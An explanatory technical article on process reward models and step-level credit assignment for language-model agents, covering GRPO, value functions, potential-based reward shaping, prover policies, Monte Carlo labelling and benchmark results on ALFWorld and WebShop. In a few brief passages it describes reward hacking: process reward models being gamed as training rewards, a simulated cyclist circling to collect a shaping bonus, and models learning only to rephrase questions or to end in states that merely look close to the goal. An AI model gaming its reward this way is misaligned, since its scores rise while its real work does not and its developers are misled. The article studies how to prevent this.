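# Process reward models and intermediate-step feedback for language-model agents

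## What is intermediate-step feedback, and why do agents need it?

Intermediate-step feedback is any signal that scores a language-model agent's individual actions, rather than only the final result as an ordinary reward does. An agent here is a language model that acts over several turns in an environment such as a website, a shell or a simulated house, reading an observation and writing an action each turn until the task ends. Researchers also call this feedback dense because it arrives at many points in an attempt. The best-known source is the process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score intermediate steps, but several newer signals need no trained scorer.

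One task in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores by typing commands, is to put a vase in a safe. An attempt at this task is recorded in *signalbench-alfworld*, a dataset of steps that accompanies *SignalBench*, a testbed for dense feedback. The agent's third action was "go to shelf 3", but it was already there, and the environment returned "Nothing happens." The agent then examined shelf 3, tried shelves 4 and 5, and found all three empty. With its seventh action, it found a vase at shelf 6. The dataset gives the whole attempt a positive return, so it counts as a success.

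Someone who sees only that the agent succeeded cannot tell that its third action was wasted. The useless command, the sensible but fruitless looks at shelves 4 and 5, and the move that found the vase all share one reward. If the agent had found the vase and then run out of turns, they would all have shared a zero, and finding the vase would have counted against the agent as much as walking to a shelf where it was already standing.

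### One reward for a whole attempt

The terms for this problem come from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A step is one agent turn, meaning everything the model writes before the next observation, including its reasoning. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and for these agents the policy is the language model. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) write it as π(a | s, x), the probability of action a in state s on task x. An outcome reward is a score given only at the end of a trajectory, usually for success or failure. Credit assignment means working out which steps were responsible for that outcome.

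Much of the research on agents starts from one training method and tries to improve its credit assignment. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of attempt i:

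A(i) = (R(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses typical settings for ALFWorld, with eight attempts per task, at most 50 steps per attempt, and a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each success has an advantage of 7.5 / 4.33 = +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −2.5 / 4.33 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two successes and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures. If the vase attempt is one of the successes, "go to shelf 3" and "go to shelf 6" both receive +1.73. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

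(The same settings do include one crude step-level signal, a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action, which the arithmetic above leaves out.)

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups with nearly uniform results, because their deviation is small. A lone success among eight, for example, would receive +2.65 instead of +1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias, and Feng and colleagues also try a version without the division. Neither version distinguishes one step from another. GRPO has a variant for process supervision, in which a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow, but somebody has to supply those step rewards first.

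In principle, training on enough attempts would separate useful actions from pointless ones. If pointless commands appear as often in failures as in successes, the updates that make them more or less likely cancel out over time, while actions that help become more likely. But this can take many attempts. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) writes that no universal multiplier based on length holds, since the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions relate to each other. This is a safer claim than an earlier estimate in the survey, which puts the signal-to-noise ratio per action at roughly a hundred times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one. Zhang also cites an observed failure called the "echo trap", in which agents trained on sparse end-of-episode rewards settle into repetitive behaviour.

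Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence that finer credit helps. Attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results, so they compared the actions taken from that state. Adding this comparison to the whole-attempt score improved performance over GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on a simulated shopping site, with no additional attempts. This suggests that the collected trajectories already contain at least some information that outcome-only training leaves unused.

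### From mathematics to agents

The idea of scoring steps developed in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without reward models, the final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for models that learned from answer correctness and 22.3% for models that learned to imitate human solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% from the best model trained directly on answer correctness still contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

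Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI scaled this up in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on these labels predicted the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities gave a score for the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a harder benchmark. On questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

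That result is about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that PRMs are often better than outcome models for selecting solutions but have a less clear advantage as a training reward, where they are prone to reward hacking (a rising score without better work).

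Agent tasks differ from written solutions in ways that affect how steps can be scored. A solution written in one pass is fully visible, so a reader can check each line against the earlier ones, and a researcher can cut the text after any line and have the model continue from there many times. An agent sees only part of its environment. In ALFWorld, for example, the text describes only the effect of the last action and what is visible at the current location, so an object the agent needs could be in any of a dozen places. On the live web, pages change between visits and calls to other software time out. Some actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, are irreversible. To retry a task from step 20, a researcher has to restore the environment, because feeding the earlier text back to the model does not bring back a file the agent deleted.

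Agents' attempts are also much longer. Zhang puts a GSM8K solution at 200 to 800 tokens in a single turn, and typical agent tasks at 10 to 100 or more turns. Repairing real software in the SWE-bench benchmark takes 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) describes trajectories with hundreds or thousands of actions. Most of those actions are routine, but a few, such as choosing a tool or where to look for a bug, can decide the outcome. GRPO gives these no more weight than the formatting of a reply.

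The notion of a correct step transfers worst from mathematics to agents. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators for the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone before the right solution was reachable. In the vase example, walking to shelf 3 twice asserts nothing false and needs no undoing, and looking at the empty shelf 5 was reasonable because the agent did not know where the vase was. The recorded steps therefore contain no major mistake by the mathematical standard, yet the second walk to shelf 3 was useless. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that whether a single agent action is correct is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. The question then becomes how much a step improves the chances of success, which is the quantity a value function describes.

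### What the scores are for, and what they cost

Step scores have three main uses. As a training reward, they supplement or replace the outcome reward, so that "go to shelf 3" and "go to shelf 6" are no longer reinforced equally. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N attempts and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is harder to do when an agent acts on real accounts than when it solves mathematics problems, because eight attempts at a shopping task could result in eight purchases. Step scores can also guide selection within a single attempt. *QLASS* (2025) uses estimated step values to guide an agent's choice of action at each turn.

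The third use is monitoring. W&B's *View agent signals*, the documentation for a commercial developer tool, describes automatic ratings and tags that flag quality and safety problems in agents' conversations. These apply to each exchange between user and agent, which may contain many steps. Abstention is an earlier, related technique. When Uesato and colleagues let their model decline the 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the error rate on final answers fell to 2.7%.

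The requirements for a score depend on how it is used. Selection only requires the score to rank better attempts above worse ones. Monitoring requires a threshold that means the same thing across tasks. Training is the most demanding use, because the policy changes in whatever way raises the score, including ways the score's designers never examined.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues sort 21 methods into seven families. The grouping below is based on what a developer must have. A rollout is a run of the agent in its environment, here usually one that continues from an intermediate point. A gold answer is the known correct result.

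| Family | How it scores a step | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned process reward model | A trained model predicts the quality of the step | Human labels, or rollouts from which to compute labels |
| Probability ratio | Compares the action's probability under a trained model and under a reference model, such as the starting model | A second model, often an earlier copy of the agent, and outcome labels for training |
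| Intrinsic signal | Uses the agent's own confidence, or its uncertainty over the next token | Nothing extra; versions that track the probability of the right answer need a gold answer |
| Self-distillation | Compares the agent's token probabilities with those of a copy that sees extra information | A gold answer, a written skill, a past attempt or similar help |
| Similarity to a goal | Measures how close the current state is to a description or picture of the goal | A second model that turns states into comparable vectors, and a stated goal |
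| Prompted judge | Has a language model grade the step on request | A second model, or the agent's own model with a new prompt |

These needs limit where a signal can be used. Rollouts are the main burden for agents because each one requires running the environment again. Training tasks have a gold answer but a customer's new request does not, so a score that depends on one can train an agent but cannot monitor it in deployment. Self-distillation is designed to work within this limit. In the *SEED* (2026) comparisons, for instance, the self-distilled agents use written skills during training and then act on the ordinary interaction history alone.

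### The usual test environments

Five environments recur in this literature:

- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), offers six types of household chore in text form, such as heating an object and putting it away, with 3,553 training tasks.
- WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must search for, find and buy an item that fits an instruction; *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) allows 15 turns and reports a graded score beside the success rate.
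- ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary-school science, with tasks such as boiling a given substance; *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) counts 3,194 training tasks.
- Search question answering has the agent send queries to a search engine before it answers a factual question; *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) reports accuracy on seven question sets.
- tau2-bench puts the agent in a customer-service role, where it talks with a simulated user, calls tools and has to follow the company's rules.

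ALFWorld and WebShop, the most common pair of benchmarks, have short tasks. Zhang puts them at 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a signal that works there has been tested on a milder credit-assignment problem than that of a hundred-turn software repair.

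## What should a step score estimate?

A value function gives the reward that an agent can expect from a certain point in a task. Reinforcement learning uses three versions of it. The lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, define two of them for an agent that follows policy π from state s and receives rewards R1, R2, R3 and so on:

V(s) = E[R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …]

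Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and s′ is the state after the action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s), the state value, is the expected return from s. Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage is the difference between them:

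A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take, so the advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. In many agent tasks, the only reward is a 1 for success at the end. Without discounting, V(s) is then the probability of success from s, and the advantage is how much the action changes that probability.

### Four meanings of a good step

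Calling a step "good" can mean four things. The step can be correct, meaning it contains no mistake, which is what human annotators of mathematical solutions usually judge. It can be promising, meaning success is likely after it (a high Q). It can make progress, meaning success is more likely after it than before. Or it can be causally responsible for the outcome, meaning the result would have been worse if the agent had done something else.

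*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step rewards should measure progress. In one of its examples, a model restates a mathematics problem before solving it. This step is correct, and it is also promising if the model was already likely to solve the problem, but it makes no progress. The paper adds that a step can be useful without being correct, because a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

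They object that Q mixes the quality of an action with the quality of the position the agent was already in. This matters in beam search, where a model extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. Ranking by Q keeps the first step and discards the second. In their experiments on mathematics problems, searching with both Q and a measure of progress was eight times as compute-efficient as searching with Q alone.

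In a written solution, progress and advantage are the same thing. Adding a line always produces the same next text, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′). An agent's environment can respond in unexpected ways, and the change in value then has two parts (leaving out discounting and intermediate rewards):

V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is luck, which averages to zero over many repetitions. If an agent reloads a page just as a broken server recovers, the value rises, but the reload did not cause this, since the value would have risen just as much if the agent had waited.

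### The vase example in numbers

The SignalBench dataset includes values for three of the steps in the vase attempt, all powers of 0.95. A reward of 1 for success, discounted by 5% per turn, would produce this pattern, so one fewer factor of 0.95 means success one turn sooner.

In these rows, the recorded Q of an action is the value of the next state. The textbook formula multiplies that value by the discount because the action takes a turn, giving Q = 0.95 × V(s′). The table compares the two conventions.

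| Action | V before | V after (recorded Q) | Recorded Q − V | Textbook advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine shelf 3, which is empty | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0 | −0.033 |
| Go to shelf 5, which is empty | 0.698 | 0.735 | +0.037 | 0 |
| Go to shelf 6, which holds the vase | 0.735 | 0.815 | +0.079 | +0.039 |

The textbook column is easier to interpret. Examining shelf 3 used a turn and brought success no closer, so its advantage is negative. Going to shelf 5 used one turn and brought success one turn closer, which only matches the policy behind the labels, so its advantage is zero. Going to shelf 6 used one turn and brought success two turns closer, so its advantage is positive. The recorded convention instead treats examining shelf 3 as neutral and gives going to shelf 5 a positive score. Training an agent on these numbers would therefore reinforce different actions depending on the convention.

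The labels probably also overstate the value of states in which the agent still has to search. They are Monte Carlo estimates, made by running a scripted policy onward from each state and recording the returns. The dataset keeps the maximum return for each state, which reflects the luckiest run, although V is defined as an average.

The estimates are also noisy. In another attempt in the dataset, the agent has to put a watch in a safe and examines a closed drawer. The drawer stays closed and nothing is lost, but the action has a Q of 0 and the next state has a value of 0.175.

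Q also depends on what the state s includes. For an agent that had seen neither shelf, 5 and 6 were equally sensible guesses, so if s contains only what the agent has observed, the two moves should have about the same Q. If s is the full state of the simulator, including the position of the vase, going to shelf 6 has a higher Q. Over many training tasks the vase will be in different places and the luck will average out, but a developer who monitors a single attempt may mistake a lucky guess for skill.

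### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer with a good estimate of V still has to be careful about rewarding an agent for progress, because extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, riding in circles scores higher than reaching the goal, because moves towards the goal earn the bonus and moves away from it carry no extra penalty. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for heading towards a goal and it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

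Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The developer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pays the agent for the change in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt that passes through states s0, s1, …, sT, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … = γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0)

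Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the two end terms remain. If Φ is zero once the task is over, the total bonus is −Φ(s0), which depends only on the starting state. Every attempt at a task starts in the same state, so the bonus changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. The new reward also lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions stays the same.

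Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus has this guarantee. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975, and later work extended it to potentials that change over time.

Developers can easily overlook the condition that Φ is zero at the end. Suppose an agent runs out of turns while standing at the safe with the vase in its hand. If the developer leaves the potential of that final state at 0.9, the agent keeps most of the reward for a success despite failing, and it can learn to finish in states that merely look close to the goal.

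The right bonus also depends on whether the task discounts rewards. If it discounts them by 0.95, the bonus recorded in the vase example, V(s′) − V(s), does not cancel out across steps. It is too high by 0.05 × V(s′) at each step. For the look at shelf 3, the excess is 0.033, exactly the penalty under the textbook formula. Without discounting, V(s′) − V(s) is the right form, and a wasted turn does no harm unless the agent runs out of turns. A harmless but useless step should therefore get a negative score only if the developer wants to penalize delay.

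The natural choice of potential is the value function of the best policy. The bonus then reflects the whole future effect of a step as soon as the agent takes it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) applies the theorem to language models, treating each token as an action. It shows that the advantage under the best policy is a shaped version of the original reward, so training on it preserves that policy. Wiewiora (2011) shows that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, potential-based bonuses lead to the same updates as starting from Q-values based on the potential. The bonus therefore gives the learner a head start without changing its goal. GRPO stores no Q-values, so this equivalence does not directly apply to it.

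### Who continues the task

A state is worth more when a better agent takes over from it, so every value depends on the policy that continues the task. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the prover and write it μ, to distinguish it from the policy π that they are training. In their method, the weight on each step in training is

Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the expected outcome under the policy being trained. The second is the progress the step makes for the prover, weighted by α.

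They argue that using the agent itself as the prover adds nothing. Training on outcomes already raises the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, on average, so adding the agent's own advantages pushes the policy in the same direction. But this argument is about the average update, and real training uses a limited number of attempts. A separate estimate of the agent's own advantages can still reduce the noise, which may be why Feng and colleagues' same-state comparisons improved on GRPO.

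Another problem is that an agent that rarely succeeds has a near-zero chance of success before and after almost every step, so its advantages are close to zero too. An expert prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem from nearly anywhere. It succeeds just as often after the model merely restates the question, and it still succeeds after many mediocre steps. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on the Q-values of strong provers, the models ended up only rephrasing the question.

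A useful prover lies somewhere in between. One way to build it is to let the original model try K times from a given point and keep the best result. If the model alone succeeds with probability Q, the best of K attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − Q)^K

The table applies this formula to two invented pairs of actions, one on a hard problem and one on an easier problem.

| Prover | Hard problem: success after each action | Gap | Easier problem: success after each action | Gap |
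|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2.0% and 5.0% | 3.0 points | 20.0% and 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Best of 4 | 7.8% and 18.5% | 10.8 points | 59.0% and 93.8% | 34.7 points |
| Best of 32 | 47.6% and 80.6% | 33.0 points | 99.9% and 100.0% | 0.1 points |

The better action ranks higher in every row. More attempts make the difference between the actions easier to see on the hard problem, but 32 attempts almost eliminate it on the easier one.

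Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the actions the policy tries, and falls when the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which actions are good. It does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy. In a toy task where a model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens, a medium-strength prover made training ten times as sample-efficient as training with outcome rewards alone, but much weaker and much stronger provers did not help.

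Experiments on MATH problems with Gemma 2B, 9B and 27B models gave similar results. For search with the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27B model did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself. Search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards gave more than 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards, with about a sixth of the samples. The 2B model was the best prover for training both itself and the 9B model, although the models being trained soon overtook it.

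These are strong results, but they all come from mathematics. An agent's prover would also need a restored copy of the environment at every step it continues from.

Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change in the prover's value, so their method also loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If each step were also credited with all later changes, the changes would telescope and the average update would point in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. Crediting only the step's own change lets the prover influence the policy, but a prover that scores steps badly can then steer the policy wrong. They therefore require that the prover and the policy not disagree too much.

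### When a step's effect can be known

To hold a step responsible for an outcome, one has to know what would have happened without it. Zhang defines the effect of an action a as an average difference in final reward:

Δ = E[R(attempt with a) − R(attempt with a′)]

Both attempts start from the same state, and a′ is an alternative action. The researcher has to declare the source of a′ and the protocol for everything after the step, including the policy that continues, the turn limit, the test for success and the treatment of randomness. If the alternatives come from the agent's own policy and the agent continues after the step, Δ is the ordinary advantage. The same step can have a different effect if the alternative is to do nothing. A claim that a step contributed 0.2 to success therefore means little without a stated alternative and protocol.

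Zhang's first result is that if a researcher restores the same state, tries both actions and uses the same protocol afterwards, the average difference between the paired runs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. For the trip to shelf 5, the researcher would return the simulated house to the moment before the move, run several attempts with that command and several with alternatives, and compare the success rates. Using the same random seeds in both branches can reduce noise without changing what the experiment measures.

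The restored state has to include everything that affects the outcome. Even the model's internal state can differ if the researcher only feeds the earlier text back to it. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much their results vary. An effect smaller than this variation is not evidence that the step mattered.

The second result concerns logs, and it is negative. Without restored states or strong assumptions, a record of text, actions and outcomes may not determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, which the following story makes concrete. An agent can use command 0 or command 1, and the machine has a hidden setting, 0 or 1, with equal probability. The log omits the setting, but the agent's choice always matches it, perhaps because the agent saw a screenshot that nobody saved. Every attempt succeeds. Two different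 worlds would produce this same log:

| Hidden setting | Command used | Logged result | Other command in world A | Other command in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Success | Would succeed | Would fail |
| 1 | 1 | Success | Would fail | Would succeed |

In world A, command 1 always works and command 0 works half the time, so choosing command 1 over command 0 raises the average chance of success by 1/2. In world B, the same choice lowers it by 1/2. Both worlds produce the same log however long it gets, so more data would not help tell them apart.

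Logs are enough to identify an action's effect if the recorded state includes everything that influences both the agent's choice and the outcome, and if the agent had some chance of taking each action. The first condition often fails because agents see only part of their environment, and their logs may contain even less. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, only 10 explicitly addressed partial observability. The sample was not random, so the proportion may differ in the wider literature.

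Zhang therefore treats the scores of process reward models, judges and probability ratios as predictions unless someone has checked them against reruns. Such predictions can still be useful, but they don't show that a step causes success. For example, a model trained on thousands of attempts may correctly predict that agents that reread an error message usually succeed, even if those agents succeed because they are more careful in general. Rewarding the rereading could then produce agents that reread more without fixing more errors.

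### Order and scale

A score used to choose among actions in one state only has to rank them correctly. Doubling every score or adding 10 to each doesn't change which action scores highest. Best-of-N selection likewise only needs a correct ranking of whole attempts. Beam search compares steps taken from different states, so their scores also have to share a scale.

Training depends on the actual numbers, which determine the size and direction of each update. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three vase steps would have the same order as the textbook advantages of −0.033, 0 and +0.039, but using them directly as advantages would reinforce all three steps, including the wasted look at shelf 3. Subtracting the average score of the actions available in a state would correct the zero point. Setlur and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes access to every action in a state, in which case it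 makes no difference whether the score is a Q-value or an advantage. An agent in training usually tries only one or a few actions from each state, so it cannot rely on subtracting the average.

Training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The best-of-32 prover orders the two actions on the easier problem correctly, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points barely affects training. Multiplying all its scores by a large constant would widen that gap, but it would also magnify the 33-point gap on the hard problem and any errors in the scores by the same factor. The benchmark by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tests whether a score orders actions by their Q-values. A high result is therefore good evidence that a score can select actions within a state, but weaker evidence that it is useful for training.

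Measuring progress by subtracting one score from another removes any constant the scorer adds to both, but the difference can still have the wrong sign. *Agent Step Value* (2026) audits how the apparent gain from a step changes with the scoring configuration, such as the prompt or the way of reading off the answer. Scoring the same step under a second configuration can reverse the sign of its gain. Rewording a scorer's prompt may therefore turn a reward into a penalty for the same step.

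## How are step values learned from rollouts and labels?

The most direct way to estimate the value of a state is Monte Carlo labelling. A developer stops a recorded attempt after some step, has a model continue from that point K times, and records the share of continuations that succeed. If the developer stops the vase attempt just after the agent reaches shelf 5, and six of eight continuations get a vase into the safe, the label for that step is 6/8 = 0.75. After labelling the steps of many attempts this way, the developer trains a process reward model to predict the label from the text up to each step. The trained model can then score new steps without running any continuations.

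In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to replace human annotators in mathematics. A model they call the completer finished each partial solution eight times, and they compared the final answers with the known one. This produced step labels for about 440,000 solutions. They then trained Mistral-7B using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward at the end of each reasoning step. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step scores added only about two points on each benchmark.

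### Noise and cost

If the true chance of success from a state is p, a label from K continuations has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / K)

With K = 8 continuations and a success probability of p = 0.5, the label's standard error is 0.18, so a step with an even chance of success will often get a label as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Progress is harder to measure because it is the difference between two labels. If both states have an even chance, its standard error is 0.25, five times a real improvement of 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per state. Although a single label is weak evidence about its own step, a process reward model can still learn from such noisy labels because it sees many similar steps and the errors partly cancel.

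For convenience, Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on a coarser label, which is 1 if any of the eight continuations reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, this hard label averages 1 − (1 − p)^8, the success rate of a best-of-8 prover. A step with a 20% chance of success gets a 1 in 83% of cases and a step with a 50% chance gets one in 99.6%, so the label barely separates them. The researchers also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four continuations matched the human labels 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more continuations, probably because a model with enough tries sometimes recovers from a wrong step. The share of successful continuations, by contrast, kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added. Even so, reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally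 well.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the task. A 50-step attempt has 49 points from which to continue, since the outcome after the last step is already known. Eight continuations from each point require 392 runs. If every run uses all the remaining steps, the runs take 8 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 9,800 steps in total, 196 times as many as the original attempt. Each run also needs a restored copy of the environment or a repeat of all the earlier actions, which may not produce the same responses.

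### Getting by with fewer restarts

*QLASS* keeps the restarts but limits them. It builds a tree for each task, in which every branch is an attempt and every node is a step. The agent starts new branches only from the early steps, such as the first three to five, and stops expanding a branch that has ended with zero reward. The method then works backwards from the ends of the branches:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

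Here r is the immediate reward, usually zero before the end, and the maximum is over the actions that the agent tried next. If three tries earned 0, 0 and 1, an average would give 0.33, but this rule gives 1 before discounting. The maximum suits *QLASS* because the agent samples several actions at each turn and takes the one with the highest predicted Q, so it should do better than its average from then on. In an environment with random responses, however, the maximum also favors branches that succeeded by luck.

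AgentPRM, the method in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), estimates step values without restarting the agent from intermediate steps. It runs the agent on the same task several times and averages the discounted returns of all attempts that took the same action in the same state. A state is the full history of observations and actions, so two attempts share a state only until they first differ. Many later steps therefore get their label from a single attempt. But avoiding restarts saves computation. Each round of training uses 10,000 attempts of at most 30 actions, or up to 300,000 turns, and eight restarts from every step could add nearly 35 million more.

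After training a reward model on these labels, Choudhury trains the agent to prefer actions with high scores, collects new attempts and repeats the process. Noise in the labels can make this training unstable. In one run with 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then mixed the labels with the advantages of a separate reference policy, estimated from 70,000 attempts. Training became much steadier and the agent reached 82%, although the reference policy succeeded only 65% of the time. This fits Setlur and colleagues' argument that a useful prover need not be an expert.

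Another of Choudhury's methods, InversePRM, works without an outcome reward. It learns from an expert's demonstrations, using the fact that two successive Q-values imply a reward for the step between them:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

The model learns Q-values that make this quantity high for the expert's steps and low for the agent's own. With 10,000 demonstrations, an ALFWorld agent improved from 64.9% to 86.6% in two rounds, close to the expert's 91.0%. Imitating the same demonstrations gave 63.4%.

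### Comparing visits to the same state

GiGPO, the same-state method by Feng and colleagues, uses a looser definition of a state and needs no value model. It treats two visits to the same environment state as a match, whatever the agent did beforehand, and compares the discounted returns that followed each action. In one of their examples, an agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another attempt, the agent clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the item. The table shows the numbers for this example, with a discount of 0.95 per turn and no division by the standard deviation.

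| Action on the results page | What follows | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | Buys it on the next turn | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong item | Goes back, opens the right item, buys it | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | Fails | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but opening the wrong item still earns a positive score because the group happens to contain a failure. With so few visits to compare, the estimates can be noisier than labels from eight continuations. GiGPO therefore adds them to the whole-attempt advantage instead of replacing it. *State2State* (2026), which tests GiGPO as one of its training methods, writes the combination as

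A = A(attempt) + ω × A(step)

where ω sets the weight of the step comparison. If no state recurs, every step comparison is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. This is likely to happen on the live web, where a changed advertisement is enough to make two visits to a page differ. Matching too loosely is also a risk, because an agent that has already ruled out an item is in a better position than one seeing the same page for the first time.

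### Learning from predictions and totals

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a separate method with the same name as Choudhury's, replaces most of the sampling with prediction, using temporal-difference estimation. Suppose the model predicts a value of 0.4 after step 5 of an attempt and 0.7 after step 6. The increase suggests that the prediction for step 5 was too low, so training raises it without running the task again. The real outcome sets the target for the last step, and repeated passes spread corrections back to earlier steps. A parameter controls how much each target relies on predictions and how much on what happened later in the attempt. However, a wrong prediction at one step can distort the targets of the steps around it.

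Their model learns two targets, which they call promise and progress. Promise is the Q-value of a step, and progress is the change in Q since the previous step. Leaving out a constant factor, the training loss is

(error in Q)² + β × (error in the change in Q)²

A model that predicted every Q correctly would also get every change in Q right, so the progress term adds no new information, but it does change which mistakes count most. The term is zero if the model overrates two neighbouring steps by 0.1 each, but it penalizes the model for overrating one and underrating the other, which helps when the model has to compare steps. Removing the term lowered performance in tests by Xi and colleagues. They treat the change in Q as the advantage, which assumes that the environment always responds to an action in the same way.

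SPA-RL, another method in Zhang's survey, learns an increment for each step and requires the increments to add up to the final reward. In a two-step success, increments of 0.5 and 0.5 meet this requirement as well as 0.9 and 0.1 do, so the model can only learn how to divide the credit from other attempts that contain similar steps. The increments also differ from changes in the value V. If an agent normally solves a task 80% of the time, the changes in V during a successful attempt add up to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 without discounting. SPA-RL's increments add up to 1, so routine steps get credit even if they did nothing to improve the agent's chances.

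### How much the agents improved

In the results below, the numbers for Choudhury and for the WebShop and TextCraft rows of Xi and colleagues are success rates in percent. The others are average rewards on a scale of 100. BabyAI is a grid world where the agent follows instructions, and TextCraft is a text game about crafting items.

| Method | Task | Base model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
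| *QLASS* | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | Llama-2-7B | 67.2 (imitation), 69.4 (best of 6) | 82.8 |
| *QLASS* | ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | Llama-2-7B | 53.0 (imitation), 57.6 (best of 6) | 66.4 |
| *QLASS* | WebShop | Llama-2-7B | 63.1 (imitation), 67.9 (best of 6) | 70.3 |
| Choudhury | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | Llama-3.2-3B | 64.9 (imitation) | 88.1 |
| Xi and colleagues | WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 (search with outcome model) | 76.0 |
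| Xi and colleagues | BabyAI | Qwen2.5-3B | 83.7 (search with outcome model) | 89.8 |
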